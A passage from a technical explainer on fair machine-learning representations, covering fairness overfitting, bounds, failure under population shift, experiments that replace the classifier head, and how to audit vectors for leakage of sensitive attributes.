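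Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found this problem in predictions. They trained networks on COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, using either the ordinary loss or one of three fairness penalties. In every case, the networks were noticeably less fair on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, sometimes to twice its size under the ordinary loss.

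They also prove a bound on the expected difference for demographic parity. It grows with the amount of information that the trained parameters contain about the training data, and with the quantity

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For 1,000 people, this is 0.004 if the groups are equal and 0.020 if one group has 50 members, which makes the bound about five times looser.

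*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives similar conditions. The information in the parameters must grow more slowly than the number of training samples, and no group's share may shrink towards zero. A network whose parameters contain little information about the sensitive attributes can still overfit the other features, so that alone isn't enough. Both papers analyse parity gaps in predictions rather than dCov², but the same overfitting can affect a representation.

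The earlier bound by Shi and colleagues compares a trained encoder's dependence with that of the best encoder for the same λ. The bound tightens as the training set grows, but very slowly for long input vectors, and the best encoder's dependence need not be zero. With 768 input features, and functions known only to have bounded slopes, the underlying error bound falls roughly like $n^{-1/770}$, so halving it would take about 10²³² times as many people. The rate is better for very smooth functions. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not do.

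Computing the unbiased estimate with the encoder frozen, on people who were not in the training data, is more useful because it removes the effect of overfitting. The result is still only a value of dCov², so the limits described above apply.

### When the population changes

A representation that is exactly independent of the sensitive attribute in one population can depend on it in another. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that a representation can guarantee demographic parity for every later classifier and every population only if it gives everyone the same vector. This holds even if the rule that links inputs to true labels never changes. A similar result holds for equalised odds.

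For example, suppose R is 1 for half of the women and half of the men and 0 for the rest. A recruiter then uses the encoder on a website where R is 1 for 80% of the women and 20% of the men. A head that labels everyone with R = 1 as a surgeon has no parity gap in the original population but a 60-point gap on the website.

A milder change is enough to break demographic parity. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers changes only in the share of each class within each group. For instance, more women might become surgeons, while female surgeons continue to have the same kinds of biographies. A classifier that does better than chance within each group generally can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change.

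For example, the parity predictor from the earlier table labelled 45% of each group as surgeons. Among women, it correctly labelled every surgeon and mislabelled 21% of the others as surgeons. If the share of surgeons among women rises from 30% to 40%, it labels 53% of women as surgeons but still 45% of men.

Conditional independence still holds when only the proportions of classes and groups change, because the distribution of vectors within each class and group stays the same. It can fail if female surgeons start writing their biographies differently. The only way to check is to measure dependence again where the classifier is used, which requires knowing the sensitive attribute of some people there.

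### Replacing the head

Shi and colleagues tested how well fairness persists in practice. They froze each encoder, discarded its head and trained a new classifier with one hidden layer, using the prediction loss alone. The gaps below are the recognition and score gaps from the section on accuracy, in points. Each cell gives the unpenalised reference, then the original head, then the new one:

| Data | Recognition gap | Score gap | Change in accuracy with the new head |
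|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.55 / 3.43 / 3.47 | 12.46 / 7.31 / 7.52 | +0.08 |
| Bank | 2.42 / 2.25 / 2.73 | 11.31 / 8.23 / 8.66 | −0.42 |
| BIOS | 15.59 / 9.01 / 9.52 | 6.67 / 6.24 / 6.83 | −0.11 |
| MOJI | 38.95 / 10.47 / 10.93 | 39.86 / 8.41 / 9.12 | −0.43 |
| CelebA: wavy hair, by gender | 29.14 / 3.49 / 5.49 | 48.13 / 18.04 / 19.54 | −0.65 |

The new head raised the recognition gap, which is based on true-positive rates, by at most 0.51 points on the tabular and text datasets and by 2.00 points on CelebA. Most of the large improvements therefore remained, including 92% of the reduction in the recognition gap on the biographies. Small improvements sometimes disappeared. The new head had a larger recognition gap than the reference on Bank and a larger score gap on the biographies.

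The CelebA row shows only one of twelve combinations of task and sensitive attribute. In another, predicting attractiveness with gender as the sensitive attribute, the recognition gap rose from 2.9 to 5.9 points.

The new heads were trained to predict the same labels as the old ones, so their training rewarded using gender only where it helped predict those labels. The experiment doesn't include classifiers trained to recover the sensitive attribute, so it doesn't show what a hostile firm could do with the vectors. Shi and colleagues also note that it doesn't test their numerical bound, which applies to a different class of heads.

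The experiment also lacks a comparison with an encoder trained under an output penalty. Such an encoder might have kept much of its fairness with a new head too. The experiment therefore shows that the gains persist, but it can't establish whether this is because the penalty acts on the representation.

### Auditing for leakage

An encoder trained with a dCov² penalty has been optimised against that particular measure, so its final dCov² is weak evidence about how well other methods can recover the sensitive attribute from its vectors. Training classifiers on the vectors tests this more directly.

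Adversarial methods have the same problem, since even if the best classifier of one type fails, another type may succeed. In one variant of Öztürk and colleagues' method, the gender classifier used during training had a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8%, but a network trained afterwards on the finished vectors reached at least 62.2%, which corresponds to a possible parity gap of 24 points. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) repeated adversarial training with 100 random seeds on a synthetic example and found that it rarely hid the attribute completely.

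Öztürk and colleagues fix the encoder and then train four types of classifier: logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine with a Gaussian-type kernel. They test each one on people who were not in its training data and report the highest balanced accuracy of the four. If the same people appeared in both sets, a classifier could identify a person and output the gender it had learned for them.

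The types of classifier complement one another because one can detect information that another misses. After one method had removed all linearly readable information about gender, logistic regression scored 48.0%, but the neural network scored 96.0%, slightly more than before the removal. Logistic regression would also miss almost everything in the example with correlated pairs. With enough labelled people, a nearest-neighbour classifier could detect the alternating points, which a smooth network might not learn.

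Several details can make leakage look lower than it is:

- **Scale and group sizes.** When one encoder gave everyone nearly the same vector, a network trained on the raw vectors assigned everyone to the larger group. Öztürk and colleagues standardise the inputs and weight the groups equally in the classifiers' training loss.
- **Different training data.** When they trained the classifiers on people from the same dataset as the test people, gender leakage for one encoder rose from 51.7% to 53.6%. For another, ethnicity leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, where guessing among four groups scores 25%.
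- **Classes that predict the group.** If the penalty was conditional, the auditor should train and test within each class. Otherwise a gender classifier can score above 50% just by recognising occupations.

Reports of leakage should also include accuracy on the original task. Two methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested brought gender leakage close to 50% by making everyone's vectors almost identical, and the system then accepted fewer than 0.1% of genuine pairs.

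A penalty should be credited only with what it achieves beyond simple compression. Keeping only the 22 main directions of variation in the face vectors, without using gender labels, reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, while the system still accepted 82.3% of genuine pairs.

If an audit's classifiers predict the attribute clearly better than chance on new people, the vectors reveal it. The vectors may still reveal it if the score is at chance, because other classifiers, or the same ones with more training data, might predict it.
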